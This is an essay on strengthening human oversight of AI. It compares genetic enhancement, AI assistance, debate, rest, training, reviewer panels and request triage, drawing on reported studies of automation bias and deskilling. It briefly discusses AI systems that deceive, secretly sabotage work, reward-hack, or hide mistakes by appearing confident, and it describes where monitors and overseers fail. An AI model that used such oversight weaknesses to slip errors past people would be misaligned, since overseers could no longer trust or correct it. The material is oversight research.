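Gains of a few IQ points would not produce the researchers "beyond Einstein" whom some supporters of amplification want. Choosing from more embryos would increase the gain. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight prioritizes in vitro gametogenesis, which grows eggs or sperm from ordinary body cells. A couple might then have a hundred embryos instead of ten. But the expected highest score rises slowly with the number of embryos, so ten times as many would add only about 3 points if the genetic predictor has an R² of 0.10.

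Repeated selection would get around this. A laboratory would turn stem cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine those to make new embryos, and select again, repeating this for several generations before anyone was born. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that five rounds of one-in-ten selection would gain somewhat under 65 points, again assuming a nearly complete score. At an R² of 0.10, five rounds would gain at most about 26 points, even if every round worked as well as the first.

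The unproven step is turning cultured human cells into eggs and sperm that reliably produce healthy children. DNA carries chemical marks that switch genes on and off, and the body resets many of them when it makes eggs and sperm. A cultured cell can have the right DNA sequence but the wrong marks. Cells also pick up mutations as they divide, and each extra round of selection requires more divisions.

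The weights may also become less accurate with repeated use. Researchers fit them to ordinary people, who carry a mixture of helpful and unhelpful variants. After several rounds, an embryo would have a combination that no living person has, and nobody knows whether the effects would still add up.

### Editing embryos

Gene editing could change variants directly instead of relying on the combinations embryos happen to inherit. The main obstacle for intelligence is knowing which variants to change. Neighbouring stretches of DNA usually pass from parent to child together, so a variant that has no effect on IQ can still predict it if it sits next to one that does. Selection can use such a marker because an embryo that inherits it usually inherits its neighbour too, but editing the marker alone would not affect intelligence.

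If, for illustration, each causal variant is worth 0.1 points and half of the chosen variants turn out to be only markers, a hundred edits would yield 5 points, about as much as selection from ten embryos. Each edit would also risk cutting the DNA in the wrong place. Making that many accurate edits in one embryo is a second unproven step, and Anomaly thinks it may be years away.

Companies are still working on a much easier version. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports on Origin Genomics, a New York company trying to show that repairing disease-causing genes is worth the risk. Two other start-ups, Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics, have closed without announcing a scientific breakthrough, one for lack of money and the other after its founders fell out. *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (凤凰网, 2026), a summary of *Financial Times* reporting, adds that investment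 continues, with the San Francisco company Preventive having raised nearly $30 million from investors including Sam Altman and his husband. These companies say their first aim is to prevent inherited disease, though some of their supporters also talk about intelligence.

### Editing adult brains

Editing genes in adults' brains is the only genetic route that could help today's overseers. GeneSmith and kman proposed it in a 2023 LessWrong post, *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible*. They would use fatty particles or harmless viruses to carry editing molecules into the brain to change many intelligence-linked variants at once. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* also covers the idea.

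Delivering the edits to an adult brain is the biggest unproven step. At its earliest stage, an embryo is a single cell, and every later cell inherits a change made to it. An adult brain has about 86 billion neurons, and the editing molecules would have to reach a large share of them without provoking a dangerous immune reaction. Each neuron would also need most of the edits. If each edit succeeded in half of the neurons, different cells would end up with different sets of changes, with unknown consequences.

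Even if the edits were delivered perfectly, they might raise adults' intelligence less than hoped. Some variants probably affect intelligence by shaping the brain before birth or in childhood, and changing them at age 30 may do little. Nobody knows what share of the variants work this way. Finding out cautiously would be hard, because the effect of one edit worth 0.1 points is far too small to detect in a trial. The first informative experiment would have to make many permanent changes to the brains of healthy people.

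### When a selected child could start work

Suppose a couple already has tested embryos and transfers one in December 2026. The child would be born in about August 2027 and turn 18 in August 2045. With a four-year degree and two years of experience, they could be a qualified overseer in about 2051. For methods that do not exist yet, the development time comes on top:

earliest start = year the method is ready + about 19 years + years of training

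If we assume that repeated selection becomes safe in 2036, the first overseers born through it would reach adulthood in about 2055 and finish the same training in about 2061.

If the workload doubled every year, it would grow more than 400,000-fold by August 2045. Growth that fast may well stop long before then, but even if the workload doubled only every five years, there would be about 13 times as much to review. By contrast, a gain of 5.2 IQ points is an effect size of about 0.35. If the whole gain carried over to spotting errors, the overseer in the earlier example would catch 5.7% of them instead of 5.4%.

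An employer could do better straight away by testing applicants. Giving a good IQ test to two people from the general population and hiring the higher scorer gains about 8 IQ points on average over hiring one at random. Applicants for a skilled job vary less than the general population, which reduces the gain, but there are usually more than two of them, which increases it.

The case for selection is better if it is used across a whole population. If every child in a generation gained 5 points, the share with an IQ above 145 would rise from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 260. Selection would thus increase the number of such people, which hiring tests cannot do. This would matter for research that depends on rare talent, such as the work Yudkowsky and Soares want done during a halt. But it would require almost universal IVF and take a generation.

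Enhancing people genetically before birth therefore makes sense only if AI development stops for decades, or is so slow that people in the 2050s face much the same problem as people today. Supporters can reply that the long lead time is a reason to start early, since nobody can make up the lost years if a halt does come, and this is a fair argument for funding the research.

### Consent and the choice of career

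An adult can decide whether to take a drug or have an implant, but parents who choose an embryo's genes to produce an overseer are planning the working life of someone who has no say. In *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, Ishii (2026) warns of false expectations and of treating children as objects. He notes that children may not turn out as their parents hoped, partly because they make their own choices, and suggests that policymakers consider banning polygenic selection, with possible exceptions later for serious diseases.

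Gene editing alters an embryo that could have become a child without the change, so that child can grow up to object to what was done to them. Embryo selection determines which child is born. A selected child can't say they would have been better off if their parents had chosen another embryo, because they would not exist, but they can still object to being raised for the job of overseeing AI. In *The Ethics of Genetic Cognitive Enhancement* (2020), de Araujo argued that selection deserved more attention than it was getting because it would probably reach the market before editing, as it since has.

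Children selected for higher intelligence would also have many other careers open to them, some better paid than checking an AI system's work. If one in a hundred went into oversight, a programme would need a thousand births to produce ten overseers. Nucleus charges $9,999 for screening, so testing alone would cost about $10 million. Steering the children towards the work from an early age might improve the odds, but it would mean treating them in the way Ishii warns against.

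## AI assistance as a form of enhancement

Overseers can use AI assistants today, rather than waiting until the 2050s. An assistant might summarise a long log, find evidence for a claim or flag a suspicious command. It can also supply knowledge that the overseer lacks. This can ease one of the five bottlenecks in human supervision, verification limited by the overseer's expertise, which drugs and implants do little to ease. Researchers have also tested AI assistance on people who were judging the work of AI systems, which no drug or implant trial described so far has done. The results were mixed.

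### Enhancing the person or doing the work

In March 2016, the computer program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a world champion at the board game Go, in four games out of five. AlphaGo could not move the stones itself, so an employee of DeepMind, the company that built it, placed them on the board. Nyholm (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement*, asks whether AlphaGo enhanced the employee. He then imagines that the employee is replaced by a man who barely knows the game and hears each move through a hidden earpiece. Spectators might think this man was the best player in the world, even though he could hardly play without the earpiece.

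Erler and Müller discuss a similar argument about calculators in *AI as IA*. A calculator gives someone the right answer to a long multiplication without making them better at mathematics, because it does the mathematics for them. Erler and Müller call anything that improves a person's decisions "intellectual augmentation" and reserve "enhancement" for whatever changes how the person functions. If better performance is enough for cognitive enhancement, the calculator and the earpiece both qualify.

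The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers's extended mind thesis could erase the distinction, because it holds that a notebook or a computer can become part of someone's mind. The tool has to be reliably at hand and easy to consult, and its owner must accept what it provides more or less automatically. An overseer's AI assistant ought to fail that last condition, because accepting its output automatically is automation bias. According to Nyholm, Chalmers has suggested that ChatGPT may work too independently of its users to extend their minds.

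Whether a tool counts as enhancement matters more in overseeing AI than in most jobs. An accountant's client pays for correct sums, whether or not a calculator produced them, and the calculator's faults have nothing to do with the accounts. But an AI assistant may have learned from much the same data as the AI it helps to check, or may even be the same model, so it may share that AI's faults. An overseer who only follows the assistant's advice could not catch the errors it misses, just as a person who only played the moves AlphaGo chose could not have saved the one game it lost to Lee Sedol.

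### Opportunity and risk

Complementarity means that a human and an AI together judge better than either alone because they make different mistakes. Shi and colleagues, whose groups of three people caught most of the unsafe robot plans they saw, measured how much complementarity is possible. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. For each item, people judged whether a chatbot's last message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or whether an agent was secretly sabotaging its work. The study left out tasks that AI models already did well, which means the AI would score higher on ordinary material.

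They compared each group's answer with an AI model's, and defined two quantities:

opportunity = share of items on which the people are right and the AI is wrong

risk = share of items on which the people are wrong and the AI is right

Handing an item from the AI to the people gains a correct answer in the first case and loses one in the second. Someone who always knew which side to believe would score

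accuracy of a perfect chooser = accuracy of the AI + opportunity

For unaided people and the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, the items divide as follows.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
| People wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

The people scored 62.5% and the AI 65.3%. Someone who always chose the correct answer when either gave it would score 78.0%, a big gain over both. The gain would be bigger if the people's mistakes and the AI's were independent, because both would then be wrong on only 13% of items (0.375 × 0.347), and the score would reach 87%.

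A second AI model complements the first less well than a person does. The correlation in which items each got right was 0.41 between people and either AI model (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical), but 0.60 between the two models, Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. On seven of the eight datasets, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although Gemini was slightly more accurate than people overall. Buying the assistant from a different company than the AI under review therefore gives only partial independence.

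### When help makes people agree with the AI

Shi and colleagues then gave raters two kinds of assistance. In one, Sonnet produced up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale, and the rater picked one. The candidates appeared in random order, without the model's confidence, to discourage raters from defaulting to the model's top answer. In the other, Gemini divided the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

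| Assistance | Accuracy on all items | Where that AI was wrong | Where that AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | up 7.3 points |
| Subtasks (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | up 11.5 points |

With assistance, raters became more accurate on items the AI already had right, where they weren't needed, and less accurate on items where they could have corrected it. These effects nearly cancel, so overall accuracy hides them. With Sonnet's candidate answers, the opportunity to correct the AI shrinks from 12.7% of all items to about 7.1%, so even a perfect chooser would now reach only 72.4% accuracy.

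The losses include accuracy on unsafe plans, where errors matter most in oversight. On the detailed robot task plans, it fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with subtasks, while accuracy on safe plans rose.

For example, a chatbot in one test item had answered a question about a user's risk of eating disorders in a way that assumed the user was male. When asked directly about the user's gender, it said it had no information. All three unaided raters correctly called this deceptive. Sonnet's candidate answers included both "deceptive" and "not deceptive", each with a reason. Two of the three assisted raters chose "not deceptive", for which the reason given was that the chatbot hadn't been told the user's gender. The correct answer was also on the screen, as it often was. On the deception test, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters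 who chose one of the candidates picked the right one only 11% of the time.

The subtasks were supposed to leave the hard parts to people, but on a test of cultural knowledge the AI filled in 96% of them, and raters mostly reviewed its answers. Breaking up a task can also obscure what the overseer is looking for. In an earlier experiment by Xu and colleagues (2026), *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, subtasks helped with factual questions but failed completely at detecting deception. They identified what a conversation was about, but not whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously.

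These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues collected the data for each condition in a separate study and have no record of assigning people at random, so the assisted raters may have differed from the unaided ones. But weaker raters should have done worse on every kind of item, and the assisted raters did better wherever the AI was right, so a difference in ability alone would not explain the pattern. On two of the datasets, the AI models could search the web when answering alone but not when assisting, which may account for part of a 26-point fall on one test of factual questions.

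Choosing between human and AI answers afterwards didn't produce a gain either. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing of people with AI. Even with the best rule for each combination, picked with hindsight, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Most of the rules relied on confidence, and the AI was often confidently wrong. On the unsafe robot tasks, one rule discarded 39 correct human answers because Sonnet had given the same wrong answer all five times.

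### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that AI assistance did raise raters' accuracy. Human raters and an AI fact-checker both checked the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. The AI searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about it and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence score was the share of runs that agreed.

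The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of sentences, and individual raters were right on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right on 60.5%, while the majority answer among the raters was right on 71.3%. Using the human answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then varied what raters saw of the AI's work on those difficult sentences, with different people in each condition.

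| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Verdict and confidence | better | worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | worse |
| Opposing cases from two AI runs | no clear change | no clear change |

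Raters over-relied on the AI when they saw its verdict together with its reasoning or its confidence. This help was the most useful when the AI was right and the most harmful when it was wrong, so it brought no overall gain. Quoted evidence without reasoning or a verdict helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. It raised overall accuracy on the difficult sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%, the only significant improvement. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) had warned that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI.

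The published headline result is 91.3% accuracy, for a system that uses the AI's answer when the AI is confident and otherwise relies on groups of people shown quoted evidence. Some of the gain over the comparison figure of 89.3% probably came from practice, because that figure dates from an earlier round, before many of the raters had much experience. In a later round, unaided raters' individual accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the system reached 90.3%. By then, the quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing raters everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than giving them no help.

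The larger benefit may be in throughput. People had to judge only 280 of 1,918 sentences, about one in seven, so the same staff could cover nearly seven times as much. In the simple model of errors caught, few other changes would help nearly as much. But nobody checks the remaining sentences. The published percentages work out to about 236 AI errors, about 125 of them in sentences the AI was confident about. Those 125 make up three quarters of the errors left in the final system. That may be an acceptable tradeoff for fact-checking, but it is much less acceptable if the AI might hide its mistakes, because such an AI would try to look confident.

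The experiments by Jain and by Shi are more consistent than their headline results suggest. People move towards the AI's view when it offers answers, whether one verdict or three candidates, and much less when they get material they can judge for themselves. Fact-checking is a favourable case for providing such material, because the web has plenty of evidence that the AI did not write. For the user whose agent is about to delete branches on a shared server, the equivalent would be a plain list of the branches and their locations, taken directly from the server, with no note from an AI that the command looks routine. No study here has tested such a display on agents' commands.

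### Debate and AI critics

Another approach is debate, in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and an overseer with less expertise decides which is right. Supporters hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest recent result. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another condition, a single AI adviser argued for one side, right or wrong, and participants' accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

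Those figures are less impressive than they look. The debate group began below the 50% that guessing would score, partly because the experiment ensured that about half of the participants started with a mistaken belief, and a group that starts that low has more room to improve. The percentages also imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the other, and with groups that small, a nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be chance. The best evidence that debate helps is that when Carro and colleagues combined several judges' answers, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate among themselves added nothing.

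*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier experiment, also found that debate helped people more than a single adviser did when they judged disputed factual claims about COVID-19. The benefit was largest for people whose views were already mainstream. This is a little discouraging, since overseers most need help when they start out wrong.

Opposing arguments did not help Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers, as the table shows. Each side had only one turn, and the fact-checkers could look things up, which may have left less for a debate to add. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that an AI was right most of the time, and had some of them read its arguments for both answers before they talked to it. This did not raise accuracy overall, but it did help when the AI was wrong. An organisation that cares mainly about catching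 errors might well accept that result.

In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, participants read the AI's answer and then researched it online. They became more confident in the answer even when it was wrong. They had seen the AI's conclusion first, and people who already have a conclusion tend to look for support for it. The result may therefore be compatible with the finding that evidence helps, but the order in which people see the conclusion and the evidence may matter as much as the evidence itself.

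AI critics, which point out flaws in another model's work, have a similar record. OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, helped people find bugs in code, but people working with it did no better than the critic alone, according to Shi and colleagues. Recchia and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an early success for AI-assisted judges and concluded that it came partly from people knowing things the model did not, but this advantage gets smaller with each new model.

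An obvious response is to use AI judges instead of human ones, but even if AI judges improve, this would replace the overseer rather than enhance one. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses AI judges to train other AI systems through debate. Carro and colleagues call its results the first evidence that such training reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. But in their experiments, debate had unpredictable effects on AI judges weaker than the debaters. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be chance.

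### Does overseeing AI wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, are more worried about the effects of AI assistance over months and years than about whether it helps at the time. They build on psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation". The more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets. Yet the operator still has to take over in the rare cases the system can't handle, and those are usually the hardest.

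AI agents are an extreme example because, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi put it, "oversight degrades the overseer". Users approve one step after another without doing the underlying work, so they lose track of what the agent is doing and eventually lose the knowledge they would need to judge it.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also suggest that training could make users' approval even less careful. Companies often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and may train later versions on it. Tired users approve plans that are fluent, confident and easy to skim, so training could produce more plans like that, which users would approve with even less thought. They don't describe a system in which anyone has observed this loop.

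The argument treats two effects as one, though they need separate evidence. The first is fatigue, which sets in during a session and goes away with rest. The second is a lasting loss of skill, which is much worse for an organisation because rest won't repair it. The falling refusal rate among Anthropic's testers is probably due to fatigue or habit, since an afternoon is too short to lose the ability to read a command.

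Some of the evidence for lasting loss is weak. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite *Your Brain on ChatGPT* by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), which found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with ChatGPT. The study's 54 participants wrote with ChatGPT, with a search engine or unaided. One would expect less brain activity in people who are doing less of the writing. To show a loss, the researchers would have to test them without the tool, and only 18 people took part in the later session that did this.

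*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) is more convincing. It studied four centres in Poland that introduced an AI system for spotting polyps during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. Doctors then used the system for some examinations and not for others. The study compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with 648 done without AI in the three months after it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). The doctors were highly experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

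This is close to what Bainbridge predicted, and it happened within months. But the study is a before-and-after comparison, so something else may also have changed, such as the workload or the patients. It also can't separate lost skill from lower effort on the days without AI. Still, for an overseer, a loss of this size would matter more than any gain from a stimulant. If the chance of spotting an error fell by the same proportion, from 0.6 to 0.47, the overseer in the earlier example would catch 4.3% of all errors instead of 5.4%.

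AI assistance can also keep people from learning a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic asked 52 software developers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a programming library they hadn't used before. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant. On a quiz they all then took without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which is the part of programming most like oversight. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause than the Polish study, but the experiment covered a single short session and showed reduced learning rather than loss of existing skill.

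By contrast, Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers oversaw an AI's output, many of them with AI assistance, and their unaided accuracy rose by almost eight points between rounds. Perhaps this is because the better raters were more likely to come back. But the fact-checkers also had to judge every sentence themselves, even with the most helpful display, which is quite unlike approving an agent's fiftieth prompt. Overseers may keep more of their skill when they still do more of the judging.

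### Assistance that leaves the judging to the overseer

Losing a skill is not always bad. Erler and Müller give the example of Theodore, who leaves his investments to a trusted adviser because he would rather spend his time on other things. Nobody should blame him for never learning to invest. They are more concerned about someone who leaves every serious moral choice to an AI and can only repeat its reasons. That concern applies to overseers, because organisations employ them for their own judgement. Erler and Müller's best solution is an assistant that, like Socrates, questions its users and makes them work out the answer, so that they practise moral reasoning instead of being handed a verdict.

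Education provides some evidence that this can work. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who used an ordinary chatbot got 48% higher marks on mathematics practice problems, but scored 17% lower in an exam without it than students who had never had one. Another group used a version that gave hints written with teachers' help and avoided giving away the answer. Their practice marks rose by 127%, and they did about as well in the exam as students without AI, so the safer design prevented the harm but didn't make them better at mathematics.

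Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest that overseers record their own view before they see the AI's. This should protect their independence as well as their skill, because the organisation gets a judgement that the AI has not influenced. Earlier work on this kind of method, called cognitive forcing, found that it can reduce over-reliance on AI. But it is slower and people may like it less, so a company that chooses tools by user satisfaction could easily pick the wrong one. Shi and colleagues recommend testing the method on questions that AI answers confidently but wrongly.

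Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi don't expect better displays to be enough, because an explanation helps only someone who is still able and willing to examine it. Over-trust and fatigue reduce both. They also want organisations to measure oversight directly, by planting known errors in the AI's output and counting how many the overseer catches.

*EduPanel* (2026), an evaluation of an AI system that grades teaching videos, similarly tested experts with planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the errors planted in the AI's output and with 10% of its correct output. But spotting an error often didn't lead them to change their own ratings. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI was wrong, hardly more than the 17% they revised where it was right. An organisation that plants errors should therefore check whether overseers act on what they notice. It also has to make the planted errors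 resemble real ones, which is hard for an AI failure that nobody has seen yet.

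## Rest, training, more reviewers and slower AI

An employer can also try to reduce missed errors without enhancing overseers, by changing their hours, their training, the number of people on the job or the work the AI sends them. Researchers have tested some of these remedies on people doing real monitoring jobs, but they have seldom tested enhancement this way.

### Sleep, breaks and rotation

A night without sleep harms attention more than any stimulant in the earlier trials improved it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (Lim and Dinges, 2010) pooled 70 studies of people who had stayed awake for up to two days. Lapses of attention on simple tasks increased with an effect size of about 0.78, whereas methylphenidate improved sustained attention in rested adults by 0.42. Accuracy on reasoning tasks hardly fell (0.13, not statistically significant),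 so a sleepless overseer could probably still work out why a command is dangerous, but their attention might lapse before they start.

Few overseers miss whole nights of sleep, but the effects of short nights accumulate. In *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) limited adults to four or six hours in bed for two weeks. Their performance became as poor as that of people who had gone up to two nights without sleep, and they were largely unaware of the decline. More sleep doesn't help staff who already get enough, so the benefit depends on how badly an organisation's overseers sleep now.

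The evidence on breaks is less consistent. According to *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024), the medical database Medline lists 608 studies of the vigilance decrement, but only four took place in real workplaces. One found that radar operators got worse after 30 minutes of searching for submarines and 45 minutes of searching for aircraft. Another mixed simulated targets into live air traffic data and found no decline among 16 operators. A third, by Buser and colleagues, compared airport baggage screeners who worked for the usual 20 minutes with others who worked for up to 60. Hit rates held steady at low and average workloads, but when the workload was high, the screeners sped up and missed more threats the longer they worked.

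The fourth was a trial in English breast screening, where two experts read every mammogram, usually in the same order. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* set out the plan for the two to read half of the batches in opposite orders, so that each would be fresh for the cases the other read when tired. This made no real difference among almost 1.2 million women, with readers finding cancer in 0.88% with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order. The 2024 analysis suggests this was because the readers' detection of cancers did not fall significantly during a session, and they became faster and raised fewer false alarms.

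An earlier study, *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012), had hinted at this in more than 170,000 cases from one centre. Readers recalled women for further tests 2.3% more often in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. The extra recalls could have caught more cancers or just been false alarms. *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* cites research in which reading without interruptions lowered the recall rate but did not change cancer detection, which points to false alarms.

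Anthropic's testers became much less careful as a session went on, unlike the mammogram readers. The readers were specialists with no other task, whereas the testers were trying to get software written. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* notes that performance falls more steeply when events come quickly, tax working memory and contain faint signals, as an agent's permission prompts often do. If breaks had kept the testers at their early refusal rate throughout, they would have refused 17% of the dangerous commands instead of 13.6%. That is an improvement of a quarter, compared with a fifth in the simple model of errors caught, but they would still have approved five out of six dangerous commands.

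In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend enforced breaks, shifts that spread high-stakes work over several people, and rotation between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. They point out that these measures keep working when the overseer's judgement is failing. That is an advantage over a drug like modafinil, which may leave tired people overconfident. An organisation could also plant errors and send overseers on a break when they miss one. The three acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and a manager could later use the results against the overseer.

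The evidence that AI overseers in particular need rest is still mostly self-reported. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth describes a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers, in which those with a high degree of AI oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue. The survey can't show that oversight caused the fatigue, since people with the most AI to oversee may also have the most demanding jobs. Hallsworth suggests limiting how many systems one person supervises and keeping part of the day free of oversight.

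### Training for the job

The Good Judgment Project, a research team in a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence community, asked volunteers to estimate the probabilities of political and economic events. It randomly assigned some of them to a training module that took less than an hour and taught habits such as starting from how often similar events have happened before and averaging several estimates. Each forecaster's error score was the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that trained forecasters' error scores were 6 to 11% lower than untrained forecasters' in each of four years.

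This is a very good result for an hour's work, but the forecasters eventually found out whether they had been right. An overseer who approves a command that leaks a password may never find out, so training in judgement would need planted errors, or old cases with known outcomes, to provide that feedback.

Brain training is much less likely to help overseers. Owen and colleagues (2010), in *Putting brain training to the test*, had 11,430 people practise reasoning, memory or attention exercises online for six weeks. People improved at the exercises they practised, but not on other tests, even closely related ones. Simons and colleagues (2016) reviewed the wider literature in *Do "Brain-Training" Programs Work?* and found little evidence that the programmes improve everyday performance.

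Airports train people on the real task instead. Many objects look very different in an X-ray, and *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* reports that screeners need computer-based training to reach and maintain high detection performance. International rules require both initial and ongoing training. Similarly, people who supervise coding agents could practice regularly on logs that contain harmful commands, including a few that look like routine maintenance.

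### More reviewers

Suppose a reviewer judges 70% of cases correctly. If three reviewers judge independently and the majority decides, the panel is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

Nine reviewers reach 90.1%. To compare this with enhancement, suppose that the clarity with which a reviewer sees each case follows a bell curve, and that they judge correctly when clarity is above some threshold. A reviewer who is right 70% of the time is on average 0.52 standard deviations above that threshold. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations, if it carried over in full, would raise this average to 0.72 and accuracy to 76.6%. This conversion is generous, because trials usually measure gains against the spread between people. If overseers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, as in the earlier example, the same gain raises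 accuracy only to 72%.

The panel's figures depend on independence. Suppose that in some fraction *r* of cases all the reviewers give the same answer, perhaps because they read the same misleading summary, and that otherwise they judge independently. Then

panel accuracy = *r* × 70% + (1 − *r*) × accuracy of an independent panel

In this model, *r* is also the correlation between any two reviewers' being right.

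| Panel | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.4 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 reviewer | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 reviewers | 78.4% | 76.7% | 75.0% | 70% |
| 5 reviewers | 83.7% | 81.0% | 78.2% | 70% |
| 9 reviewers | 90.1% | 86.1% | 82.1% | 70% |

If the correlation between reviewers is about 0.2, three ordinary reviewers only match one enhanced reviewer under the generous conversion, and at higher correlations they do worse. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between people and AI models. Two people with the same training who are looking at the same screen could easily be more correlated than that. An organisation can lower the correlation by having reviewers record their answers before they confer, and by not showing them all the same AI verdict. It could also mix enhanced and unenhanced reviewers.

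Majority voting makes review worse when most reviewers miss the problem. If three people like Anthropic's testers had judged each dangerous command independently, a majority vote would have stopped only 5% of the commands. Letting any one of them block a command would have stopped 35.5%. A veto therefore suits rare and dangerous errors much better than a vote, but it multiplies false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly stops 4% of harmless commands, three independent reviewers with vetoes would stop about 11.5%.

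Extra reviewers also cost money. If an overseer costs $100,000 a year, a panel of three costs an extra $200,000 a year and gains at most 8.4 percentage points. At the same price per point, an enhancement that delivered 6.6 points would be worth almost $160,000 a year for each overseer, far more than a prescription costs. This is one of the better arguments for enhancement, but it assumes that the gain carries over from the laboratory to the job, which the knapsack and chess trials give little reason to expect.

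New staff don't have to sit on panels either. In the simple model, one overseer reviews a tenth of the output and catches 5.4% of all errors. Three who read the same tenth, each with a veto, catch 8.4%, while three who read different tenths catch 16.2%. Having more than one person review the same decision usually makes sense only for the few decisions where a single miss would be very harmful, as when the EU required two people to confirm a biometric match.

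### Less to review, and time to review it

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make, or making sure that borderline students were graded fairly.

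A developer can build this kind of selection into the system. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 requests a day and an overseer can read 100. If fixed rules approve 800 requests that cannot do harm, such as requests to read a public file, the overseer can read half of the rest. The share of errors caught rises from 5.4% to 27% if all the errors are in the remaining 200. Dangerous requests also become five times as common among those the overseer sees, which should help because people tend to miss rare targets. No drug or implant offers close to a fivefold gain, but a careless rule would let harmful requests through without any human check.

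Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all its changes together. A reviewer can see from the whole batch that a harmless-looking edit to a settings file made a later deletion possible, which is very hard to see from separate prompts. This works only for changes the reviewer can still undo, and the agent has to wait for explicit approval before making any others. If waiting raised the chance of acting in time from 0.9 to 1, the overseer in the simple model would catch 6.0% of errors, more than with a drug that improved detection by 0.2 standard deviations.

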